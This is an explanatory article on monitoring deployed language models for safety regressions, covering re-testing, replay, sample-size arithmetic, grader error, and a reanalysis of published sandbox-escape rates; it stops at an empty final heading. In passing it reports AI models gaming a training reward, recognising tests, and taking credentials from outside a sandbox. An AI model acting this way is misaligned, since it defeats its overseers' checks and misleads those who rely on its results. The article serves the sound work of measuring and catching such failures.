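# Monitoring the Safety of Deployed AI Models: Repeated Testing, Observation of Use, and the Size of Regression Each Can Detect

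## Why a safe model can change after release, and two ways to notice

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them for dangerous behaviour before release. For example, testers ask a model for help with a weapon or a fraud and count how often it refuses. The count describes the model on the day of the test, but in the months of use that follow, the company can retrain the model, a customer can adapt it, and a server fault can garble its answers. Monitoring the safety of deployed models means checking whether a model still behaves as it did when it passed its tests.

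*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring as any kind of measurement once a system is in at least partial working use. It found that practitioners still lacked validated methods and even common terms.

Suppose testers send a model 100 requests for dangerous help and it refuses 95 of them. Each request is a *probe*, and the fixed set of 100 is a *battery*. A *grader*, which can be a person, a simple classifier or another language model, labels each answer safe or unsafe. The *failure rate* is the share of answers that count as unsafe under a fixed definition, here 5%. A *safety regression* is a rise in how often a deployed system behaves unsafely, compared with an earlier version or date. If the model fails on 8 in 100 such requests a month later, its failure rate has risen by three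 percentage points, and people who ask for dangerous help now get it 60% more often.

The definition of failure has to stay fixed because the failure rate depends on it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests, among other things, whether a model accepts being stopped by its operator, and counts a conditional yes as a failure. Someone who let conditional answers pass would get a lower failure rate from the same transcripts.

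Monitoring also requires deciding how large a rise has to be to matter. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) calls it a behavioural shift when a measured rate B changes by more than a threshold ε, chosen for the use at hand: |B(new) − B(old)| > ε. In its example, ε is 10 percentage points, and a medical model tells people to seek urgent help in 90% of emergencies before an update and 20% afterwards. A change that large is easy to detect. A rise from 5% to 8% counts as a shift if ε is two points but not if it is four, and it is harder to detect, because whether testers can see it depends on how many probes they send.

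### What can change behind the same name

Users interact with a deployed system, which consists of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and the *serving configuration* (everything else that shapes an answer). The serving configuration includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation), the setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, and the software and hardware that run it. A change to any part of the system can make an old test result wrong.

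The clearest case is when a company replaces a model's weights but keeps its name. OpenAI lets developers call a model named chat-latest from their own programs, and the name points to a model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the name's introduction on 28 May 2026 and updates on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A safety result for chat-latest from early June was therefore three updates out of date by mid-October. Customers can often avoid this by choosing a snapshot, a version that the company promises to keep consistent. But *Chat Latest*, OpenAI's reference page for this model, lists only the name chat-latest and no dated snapshot.

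Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran into this problem with an earlier model name of this kind. They had a language model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 20-turn conversations, and scored how often ChatGPT encouraged the ideas or pushed back. When they tested the same model name two months later, the pattern of behaviour had reversed. Their main comparison used only 14 opening scenarios, so I would not rely on the exact size of any change they report, but a complete reversal seems unlikely to be due to chance.

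Customers change weights too. Many businesses *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and this can change its behavior on subjects far from those examples. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, and its refusal rate on a short battery of harmful requests fell from 87% to 62%. Training on correct answers to the same questions instead lowered the rate to 79%, but the battery had only 35 requests, so that eight-point drop could easily be chance. If it were real, it would worry an honest business more than the larger drop.

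The reasoning setting can have a large effect on a model's answers. Kaplan also trained a version on medical answers, three-quarters of them harmful, then asked it questions about taking more resources or access than its task needed. When it reasoned before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of the version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often.

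Operators do turn this setting down to save time and money. Anthropic lowered the default in its coding product, Claude Code, in March 2026 and reversed the change in April after complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* also traces a 3% drop on one evaluation to a system-prompt instruction meant to shorten answers. Both changes reduced quality rather than safety, but a company could accidentally weaken refusals in the same way.

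Faults can also change a model's behavior. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites routing errors at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in two models it had released three days earlier, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The models' names stayed the same throughout. An outsider who sees answers change can't easily tell why, because new weights, a revised safety policy, a change in the servers and ordinary randomness can all produce the same symptom (Chishti et al., 2026).

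### Models that keep learning in use

So far the changes have come in steps, and someone could test the fixed model between them. Developers normally freeze the weights at release, and *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an October 2026 opinion column in Mint, still describes that as standard practice. *Continual learning* would end this practice, because the model would keep adjusting its weights in response to its users.

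Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how the result of a refusal test could go out of date when a model keeps learning after release. Some users respond to a refusal by explaining that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. A model that learns from user satisfaction would learn from these exchanges to refuse less. After six months, the 5% failure rate in the test report would no longer describe the model, even though nobody had attacked it or shipped an update. More frequent testing helps, but a model that learns from everything people send it may also learn from the tests.

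The same essay, from January 2026, says that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most advanced models, but a commercial product already uses something fairly close to it. The coding company Cursor retrains its model Composer on users' reactions, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that a new version ships as often as every five hours. The weights don't change between versions, and each version goes through automated tests before release, so this is very fast updating rather than full continual learning.

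Even so, Composer picked up unwanted habits. The training process at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, until the team noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward. Neither habit is dangerous in the way that helping someone build a weapon is. But at that pace, an outside audit that took a week could describe a model more than thirty versions old.

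### Asking again, or watching

*Active re-measurement* means sending the same chosen inputs to the deployed system again and scoring the answers with the same grader, so that only the system varies. If failures rise from 5 in 100 to 25 in 100, a change in what people ask can't be the cause.

A battery covers only the dangers its designers thought of, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The probes also have to run on the system that people use. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the API, the interface that other programs use. The Claude Code problems did not affect Anthropic's API, so a battery run there would have missed them.

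*Passive observation* means inferring safety from records of real use, such as conversations, user feedback, complaints and incident reports. The inputs are realistic and include some that no tester would have thought to try. But the users, the inputs and the system all change at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether a change in the records comes from the system.

Counts of unsafe answers can mislead because they depend on what people ask as well as how the model responds. Suppose 1 conversation in 100 contains a request for dangerous help, and the model fails on 5% of those requests. That makes 5 unsafe answers in every 10,000 conversations. If a news story doubles the share of people asking, the count rises to 10 even though the model hasn't changed. If instead the failure rate doubles to 10% while the share of people asking halves, the count stays at 5 despite a serious regression.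 Counting failures per dangerous request, rather than per conversation, removes this problem but doesn't help if the requests themselves become cleverer or blunter. A new model can itself cause such a shift, since people adapt what they ask to what it can do.

OpenAI uses both approaches. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company uses fixed tests to compare models and spot regressions, and also observes behaviour during training and use. It also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for failures. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) adds that the auditors' results depend on their access and resources and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use. Auditing is therefore useful for finding new kinds of failure, but it is a poor way to measure whether a known failure has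 become more common.

*Replay* combines features of the two approaches. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking a recent conversation from real use, replacing the old model's answer with a new model's, and grading the result. OpenAI built this to preview models before release, but the same steps would work on a model already in service. A monitor could replay last month's conversations through today's system, and because the openings are identical, a change in the mix of users could not explain a higher failure rate. The inputs come from real use, which a test battery's often don't, but replay won't show what people have started asking since the conversations were collected. It also requires access to those conversations, most of which the developer holds.

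### Two runs of the same model disagree

Language models' output is usually partly random, so an unchanged system can refuse a request one day and grant it the next. Chishti and colleagues saw this when they repeated coding prompts three to five times each: some answers passed every check in one run and failed in another. One model's database function also passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a hint of an unannounced change on the servers. That is possible, but with so few runs, the difference may just as well have come from the same randomness.

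This is *sampling noise*, and it is larger than most people expect. If each answer in the battery of 100 independently has a 5% chance of being unsafe, about nine runs in ten will produce between two and eight failures. Two runs of an unchanged model will differ by three or more failures about two times in five. So a monitor will often see a difference as large as 5 failures one month and 8 the next when nothing is wrong.

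Kaplan measured the noise with a *null test*, which compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model, so any difference between them is due to chance. On a battery of 180 probes, across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A three-point rise on that battery is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed.

Records of real use are noisy too. Complaints vary from week to week, and Anthropic found the first reports about Claude Code hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. More probes or more conversations reduce the noise but never remove it, so a finding of "no change" can only mean no change above a certain size. How large a regression could active re-measurement, replay and passive observation each miss?

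## How many tests it takes to detect a regression of a given size

The number of probes or conversations needed to detect a regression grows very quickly as the regression shrinks, so it helps to decide first how small a regression is worth detecting.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests for dangerous help each month. Each percentage point added to its failure rate means 10,000 more unsafe answers a month, so a rise from 5% to 8% means 30,000 more. If the operator will tolerate at most 5,000 extra unsafe answers a month, it must be able to detect a rise of half a percentage point.

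How many extra unsafe answers an operator can tolerate depends on how dangerous they are. Suppose 10,000 of those requests each month concern biological weapons, and the operator would accept at most one extra unsafe answer among them. The operator must then detect a rise of one in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points.

These thresholds involve a lot of guesswork because nobody knows how often an unsafe answer leads to injury or fraud. It is still better for an operator to write a threshold down before testing, because it is tempting to decide after seeing the result that the rise was acceptable.

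*Power* is the chance that a test detects a regression of a stated size if one has occurred. The *minimum detectable regression* is the smallest rise in failure rate that a measurement would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. The operator needs enough probes to make the minimum detectable regression no larger than the rise it has decided it must catch.

### Where the number of probes comes from

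*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out this calculation for language models, drawing on sciences that have long used it to plan experiments. When a grader marks each answer as either safe or unsafe, the calculation takes only a few steps.

Suppose a tester sends n probes to the old version and n different ones to the new version, then subtracts one failure rate from the other. The *standard error* is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into this difference. If the true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

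When nothing has changed, the measured difference lands more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in one direction or the other, only 5% of the time. The tester can therefore raise the alarm at 1.96 standard errors and accept one false alarm in every 20 comparisons. (Someone who makes the comparison every week needs a stricter line, or will get two or three false alarms a year.)

A real rise of exactly 1.96 standard errors would set off this alarm only half the time, because chance pushes the measured difference below the line as often as above it. For the alarm to go off 80% of the time, the real rise has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable regression is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of probes for each version:

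n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from squaring 2.8 before it was rounded. For a rise from 5% to 8%, the formula gives about 1,060 probes per version. With only 100 probes, a tester would detect that rise about 14% of the time. The failure rate would have to rise from 5% to about 17% for the tester to have an 80% chance of detecting it with 100 probes.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Probes per version | Failures expected before | Failures expected after |
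|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 1,060 | 53 | 85 |
| 5% | 6.5% | 3,800 | 190 | 250 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 23 | 46 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 | 77 | 116 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 20 per 100,000 | 235,000 | 24 | 47 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 15 per 100,000 | 785,000 | 79 | 118 |

Halving the rise to be detected requires about four times as many probes, because the formula divides by the square of the rise. (In the table the number grows slightly less than fourfold, because a smaller p₂ also makes the second measurement a little less noisy.) The operator that wanted to detect a half-point rise, from 5% to 5.5%, would need about 31,000 probes per version.

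The last two columns show why tracking rare failures takes so many tests. To detect a 50% increase in a rare failure, a tester needs to see roughly 80 failures before the change and 120 after it, whether the failure happens once in 100 answers or once in 10,000. At the lower rate, it takes a hundred times as many answers to collect that many failures.

The same arithmetic works on other people's published results. Kaplan gives the example of a study in which a model's misalignment rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, and asks whether the change is real. A study would need about 4,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size.

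Rates as low as 10 per 100,000 occur in practice. In material on its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported one group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or 10 per 100,000. A company with Anthropic's traffic can find 785,000 answers in its own records, but it would struggle to write 785,000 meaningfully different dangerous requests.

Paying for the answers is the easier part of testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, the word fragments that companies bill by. At that price, 785,000 answers of 500 tokens each cost about $16,000, before grading.

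Real traffic doesn't always supply enough requests, though. The invented chatbot gets 10,000 requests about biological weapons a month. If it initially failed on 1 in 10,000 of them, the rise its operator wants to catch, another 1 in 10,000, would double the failure rate. Detecting that would require 235,000 requests for each version. They would take nearly two years to arrive, and few versions stay in service that long.

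The formula's 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power are conventions, and a tester could reasonably choose other values. At 80% power, a tester misses one in five regressions exactly the size of the threshold. Where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, 90% power seems the better choice, though it takes about a third more probes. A one-sided test, which detects only rises in the failure rate, needs about a fifth fewer. But a sudden fall is also worth detecting, since it can mean that the grader has broken or that the model has begun to refuse everything.

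### Sending both versions the same probes

So far the two versions have received different probes, so some of the difference in their results comes from one set happening to be harder. A tester can remove that part by *pairing*, which means sending both versions the same probes and comparing the answers probe by probe.

Suppose the old version fails on 5% of the probes and the new one on 8%. With pairing, every probe falls into one of four groups. Perhaps 91% pass both times, 4% fail both times, 4% newly fail and 1% newly pass. The probes with the same verdict both times add nothing to the difference, so the noise comes only from the 5% that switched. If b is the share that newly fails and c the share that newly passes, the number of probes is:

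n ≈ 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

With b at 4% and c at 1%, this gives about 430 probes, each run on both versions. Without pairing, the same rise from 5% to 8% took 1,060 probes per version.

Pairing reduces the number of probes needed by more when fewer verdicts change. If the old verdict on a probe did not help predict the new one, 7.6% of probes would newly fail and 4.6% would newly pass. The formula would then give 1,060 again, the same as without pairing. This can happen when every probe has the same chance of failing and each answer is random. It is less likely after a small update, because the new model will still refuse most requests that the old model reliably refused.

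Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise that help explain when pairing works. *Data noise* comes from the tester's choice of questions, and *prediction noise* is the sampling noise that makes two runs of the same model disagree. Pairing reduces data noise but not prediction noise, which the tester can reduce by repeating each question and averaging the results. According to Wang, paired comparisons can sometimes detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can. Because the number of probes needed is proportional to the inverse square of the difference, pairing can then detect the same difference with far fewer probes.

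Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in noise, because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions. One of the paper's worked examples understates this benefit because it uses the wrong variance. The example gives 969 as the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference between two models whose scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference should be 1/12 rather than 1/9, which lowers the number to about 730.

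Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test. That is reasonable when models score in the middle of the range, but it is often too few for a safety test. If a model fails on 1% of probes, 1,000 unpaired probes per version will reliably detect a rise only if the failure rate reaches at least about 2.7%, nearly three times as many unsafe answers.

Pairing also requires the tester to keep the old version's verdict on each probe, because an overall failure rate doesn't show which probes failed. Once the company retires the old version, the tester can't collect more answers from it, and any chance error in the stored answers will affect every later comparison with them. It therefore makes sense to run the battery several times on each new release while that release is still available, even if later checks run the battery only once.

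### Why six wordings are not six questions

The formula above assumes that each probe provides independent evidence. If testers save time by writing 100 probes and having a language model rephrase each one nine times, the formula would give a misleading answer for the resulting 1,000. A model that refuses to explain how to forge a prescription will probably refuse all nine rewordings too.

Two of Kaplan's batteries have this structure, with 30 questions in six wordings each, or 180 probes. The 180 answers would carry as much information as 30 independent answers if the model treated all six wordings of a question alike, and as much as 180 if answers to the same question were uncorrelated. Between these extremes, the tester can estimate the equivalent number of independent answers by dividing 180 by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings and ρ is the correlation between answers to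 the same question. With six wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3.5 and the 180 probes are equivalent to about 51 independent ones. Kaplan therefore treats the question, rather than the wording, as the unit of evidence when calculating the margin of error.

Statisticians call such groups *clusters*, and ignoring them can make a result look far more precise than it is. Miller measured the effect on tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the standard error that allowed for clusters was three times the one that ignored them, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages, is a closer match to rewording. Its 2,500 questions gave as much precision as about 700 independent ones. Neither test is about safety, and refusals could be more or less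 consistent across wordings than maths answers are, so a monitor has to measure the correlation on its own battery.

Rewording a request is still useful because a model may refuse one version and grant another, and a test that uses a single wording could miss that weakness.

### When asking the same question again helps

Asking the same question many times raises a similar problem. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time on a set of 500 probes. If every probe has a 5% chance of an unsafe answer, asking each one ten times is as informative as writing 4,500 new probes and asking all 5,000 once. But if 25 of the probes always get an unsafe answer and the other 475 never do, the 4,500 repeat answers add no information.

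The standard error for the second model is about 1 percentage point, because the uncertainty comes from which 500 requests the tester happened to write. Pooling all 5,000 answers would give 0.3 points for both models, which is too low for the second.

Real models fall between these two. Miller works out a middle case in which the chance of success on each question is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Asking every question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats cuts it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions takes as many answers as asking each question twice, but it halves the variance.

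The advantage of adding new questions over repeating the same ones probably grows as models improve. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separated the sources of noise on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks, and found that using more distinct scenarios always reduced the total noise. It also found that stronger models varied less between attempts, which leaves less noise for repetition to remove. This consistency should also make pairing work better, since fewer probes will switch verdict by chance.

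Repeating questions helps when a tester can't get more of them. With 198 paired questions and the evenly spread difficulty described above, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable difference from about 13 percentage points to about 7.

It also helps when the tester wants to know only whether these particular probes now get different answers. In that case, as Wang points out, only prediction noise matters. Asking 50 probes 100 times each can give strong evidence that a system has changed. But the results can't show how much more often the system now fails on the thousands of dangerous requests the tester never wrote, which the operator needs to know to estimate the harm.

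Published error bars often obscure this distinction. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, lists several well-known tests whose margins of error count only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. One is Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well models work at a computer's command line. The margins published on its leaderboard, based on reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from the software that connects each model to the computer, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs.

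Miller advises against removing prediction noise by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, because this changes the behaviour under test and can even add the other kind of noise. In a safety test, it could also hide failures completely. A request that gets an unsafe answer one time in 20 at the temperature used in the product may always get a safe one at temperature zero.

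### Noise that more probes will not remove

Everything above assumes that the grader's verdicts are correct. Messing found that when the grader was another language model, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been in two applications, one of them a safety test. Taken at face value, this means that the minimum detectable regression is two to three times the stated one. A battery designed to catch a three-point rise might catch only a rise of at least six to ten points.

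In the safety part of that study, three AI graders judged four models' answers to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements between graders over particular answers added another 17%. Most answers were clearly safe, so the graders differed mainly over a small number of borderline ones. *CyclicJudge* found a larger effect on MT-Bench, where consistent differences between graders made up more than 94% of the variance at the default settings.

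More probes don't correct a grader's bias. If a grader is too lenient, having it mark another 10,000 answers makes the estimate more precise but no less lenient. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one grader's view. On the safety test, using three graders and three versions of the prompt cut the standard error by about half, with nine times as many calls. Using the full set of combinations, with eight repeats of each, cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only a further 5%.

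For spotting regressions, though, a factor of two or three is probably too pessimistic, because it includes the uncertainty about what a different grader would have said. A monitor that uses the same grader before and after an update avoids most of that uncertainty, since any leniency affects both scores and largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Kaplan makes this argument, except for changes that fall entirely within the grader's blind spots. The larger margin is right for claims about the failure rate itself, such as "this model fails on fewer than 5% of dangerous requests", or for comparing numbers from two companies with different graders.

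The cancellation also fails if the grader changes. If the grader is a model that its provider updates under the same name, the monitor could record a regression in a system that hasn't changed. A grader may also react to the style of a new version of the system, for instance by marking long, apologetic answers as safer than they are, and Messing's method doesn't measure that effect. A grader's mistakes matter much more when failures are very rare, since even a few false positives can outnumber the real failures.

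### When nothing fails

For the worst dangers, a tester hopes to see no failures at all. The formula for comparing two rates is not much use in that case, but a simpler calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that a model passes n independent probes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p equals 3/n. So if a model passes all n probes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n.

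A hundred clean probes therefore rule out only failure rates above 3%, and a thousand rule out rates above 0.3%. With a million real requests a month, a rate just under 0.3% would still produce nearly 3,000 unsafe answers. A tester needs 300,000 clean probes to show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 requests.

As before, n has to count independent probes. If 180 probes are all separate questions and produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.7%. If they are 30 questions in six wordings each, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a question, the limit is 10%.

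A clean result is even weaker evidence that nothing has changed. Suppose an update raises the failure rate on questions about nerve agents from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The model now fails a hundred times as often on these questions, but it would still get through 1,000 probes without a failure more than a third of the time. The test could therefore give the same clean result before and after the update.

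A single failure, however, can be very informative. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, a battery of 1,000 probes would produce at least one failure only about 1% of the time. One confirmed failure is therefore good reason to doubt that the rate is so low, and to start looking for the cause before there are enough failures to pass a statistical test.

For catastrophic outcomes, where even one case is too many, no realistic number of random probes can show that the risk is acceptably small. Testers can learn more by deliberately searching for inputs that make the model fail, since a single success shows that failure is possible. But if the search finds nothing, the 3/n limit doesn't apply, because the inputs weren't chosen at random.

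### The sandbox figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

These calculations can show which parts of a published safety comparison to take seriously. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are one underlying model with different safeguards. Before the release, it tested how often its models would break out of a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model away from everything else. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks were impossible to complete without leaving it.

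Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 test scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

Chance cannot plausibly explain the drop from 39% to 3.1%. Detecting a difference that large would have taken fewer than 20 scenarios per model, while detecting the drop from 39% to 21% would have taken about 100.

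If each model faced 1,800 scenarios, the test was too small to reliably separate Mythos 5.2 from Opus 5.5. The difference of 0.2 percentage points comes to about four scenarios, and its standard error is about 0.6 points, three times as large. Separating the models reliably would take about 120,000 scenarios each. If both models faced the same scenarios and gave different results on only 2% of them, a paired comparison would take about 39,000, still more than 20 times the size of the test.

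With 1,800 scenarios per model, the test could reliably detect a rise of about 1.9 points or more above Opus 5.5's rate, which would bring it to 5.2%. Sonnet 5.5's rate of 5.1% is just below that limit, but its gap from each of the two lower rates is larger than chance would normally produce. These figures assume that the scenarios are independent. If many are variations on a smaller number of situations, the margins of error are wider and Sonnet's gap is less certain.

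The table does not establish that Mythos 5.2 is slightly safer than Opus 5.5. With a 95% margin of error, Mythos 5.2 could leave the sandbox anywhere from 1.3 percentage points less often than Opus 5.5 to 0.9 points more often. If the difference were 0.9 points, Mythos 5.2 would leave the sandbox over 25% more often than Opus 5.5.

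## Building a fixed set of tests and measuring its precision

The calculations so far assume that the probes are independent and the grader is consistent. A tester has to check both assumptions for each new battery. Kaplan checked them for two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and then damaged the models to find out how much damage the battery could detect.

Kaplan had developed the method a month earlier, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), to measure whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. The method checks a battery of tests before relying on it, much as one would check a laboratory scale by weighing the same object twice and then weighing an object of known weight.

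### Writing the probes

Each probe starts as a *stem*, a question that tests for one tendency, such as letting an operator stop or modify the model. A separate language model wrote six wordings of each stem, and Kaplan reviewed them all before use. One battery of 30 stems tests whether the model accepts oversight. Another 30 test for self-interest by checking whether the model turns down resources, access or independence that its task doesn't require. The third battery has 35 single requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, excluding those about chemical and biological weapons.

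The tester has to decide which answers are acceptable before collecting any. For example, a model that could gain extra resources may seek them, decline them or hedge, and Kaplan accepts only declining. A stem stays in the battery only if no reasonable reviewer would dispute the acceptable answer. If that answer depends on who is in charge, the setting has to establish who that is, for instance through the system prompt, because any user can claim to be in charge. Without rules like these, bad questions would cause some of the failures, and in a model that rarely fails, those could outnumber the real failures.

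Kaplan describes the grader, Llama 3.3 70B, as coming from a different family than the models under test, which is true for Qwen but not for Llama 3.1 8B. Any leniency towards a related model should mostly cancel out when the tester compares two versions of that model.

To check the grader, Kaplan had reviewers label 60 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader agreed with the reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. But an AI assistant did most of the reviewing, and Kaplan personally labelled only 20 replies. Even perfect agreement on 20 replies would be consistent with an error rate of up to 15%.

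The grader's one consistent weakness was that it assigned a category even to replies in which the model had misunderstood the question, for instance by answering as though it were about the user. Kaplan repeated the analysis without these replies, discarding about a quarter of Llama's paired replies. The main results held, but three marginal ones disappeared. A battery should probably have a "no position" category from the start.

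### Measuring the noise

In Kaplan's null test, two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The differences went in both directions, so over 40 versions they averaged only 0.6 points. The 95% margin of error excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, which is what chance alone should produce. If it had excluded zero in 10, the margins would have been too narrow, and a monitor relying on them would have raised false alarms.

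A null test does not show that the grader is any good. A grader that marked every answer as safe would pass it perfectly.

The earlier study added a second null test, which checks the software. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model accepts or rejects them under a rule that leaves the probability of each possible answer unchanged. The scores should stay the same. If two ordinary runs agree but the speculative run scores differently, the fault is in the software and not the grader. Kaplan caught two bugs this way that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. A team monitoring a deployed model could run a similar test by sending it the same probes directly and through the monitoring software.

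Kaplan also measured where the noise came from. The grader caused between 2% and 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and the models' own randomness caused most of the rest. When the grader scored the same 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. A better grader would therefore hardly have improved the precision, while more stems would have. (Messing's much larger figures include disagreement between different graders.)

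The six wordings helped less in some comparisons than in others. When Kaplan compared versions of Qwen that reasoned before answering, the 180 answers gave nearly as much precision as 180 independent ones. With reasoning off, and in the comparison with the largest change, they gave only as much as about 60.

Precision depends on the model and on whether reasoning is on. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the acceptable self-interest answer about 95% of the time, and 30 stems were enough to detect a change of about 3 points. Qwen with reasoning off gave that answer about 85% of the time, and Llama about 63%. Answers varied more in these two cases, so the smallest change the same 30 stems could detect was about 6.5 to 11 points. Detecting a 5-point change would take between 50 and 140 stems.

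The 35 harmful requests were much less precise, with a minimum detectable regression of 11 to 23 points. This is a serious weakness, because willingness to help with dangerous requests is what many safety teams most want to track. If the minimum is 23 points, the battery would more likely than not detect a drop in the refusal rate from 80% to 60%, but it would still miss such a drop fairly often.

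### Damaging a model on purpose

Kaplan tested whether the battery detects real changes by varying the share of subtly harmful answers to the 6,000 medical training questions from 0% to 100%. Kaplan kept the questions and the amount of training the same, so only the harmful content differed. Each share is a *known dose*, and a series of doses shows how damaged a model must be before the battery detects it.

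The table gives the rise in self-interest failures, in percentage points, compared with the version trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With the same weights, Qwen failed more often with reasoning off than with it on, at every share of harmful training data. A tester who ran it only with reasoning on would have concluded that it resisted the harmful training until almost all of the data was harmful. The medical answers followed the same pattern. When 75% of the training data was harmful, the model gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

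Even a small amount of reasoning hid much of the damage. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, failures rose by 21 points with no reasoning but by only 5 points with reasoning limited to 256 tokens, which usually cut the model off before it had finished. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots also seemed to hide some of the damage, though that result is less certain.

This may be because the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. If so, the effects of an update whose training data includes reasoning might not be hidden in this way. Kaplan did not test that.

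The study's conditions also differ greatly from those most monitors face. Both models are tiny by commercial standards, and the damage came from deliberately harmful training rather than a company's ordinary update. Kaplan tested no closed models. Whether reasoning would hide damage this well in a model like Claude or GPT-6 is unclear, but the result is strong enough that a monitor should check.

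Ordinary fine-tuning may be a more common danger. With reasoning off, the Qwen version trained only on correct medical advice had a refusal rate on harmful requests 31 percentage points lower than the original model's, and the equivalent Llama version's rate fell by 19 points. Both drops are larger than chance would normally produce, even with only 35 requests. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, so they should be repeated, but a business that fine-tunes a model on good data shouldn't assume that the model will still refuse harmful requests as often as before.

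Most outsiders can't fine-tune a commercial model on harmful answers, but they could simulate a regression of known size by replacing some of its answers with those of a less safe model. If the deployed model fails on 5% of probes and the less safe model on 45%, swapping one answer in ten should raise the measured failure rate by 4 points. This would check the grader and the statistics, but not whether the probes can detect a real change in the model.

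### What "no change" rules out

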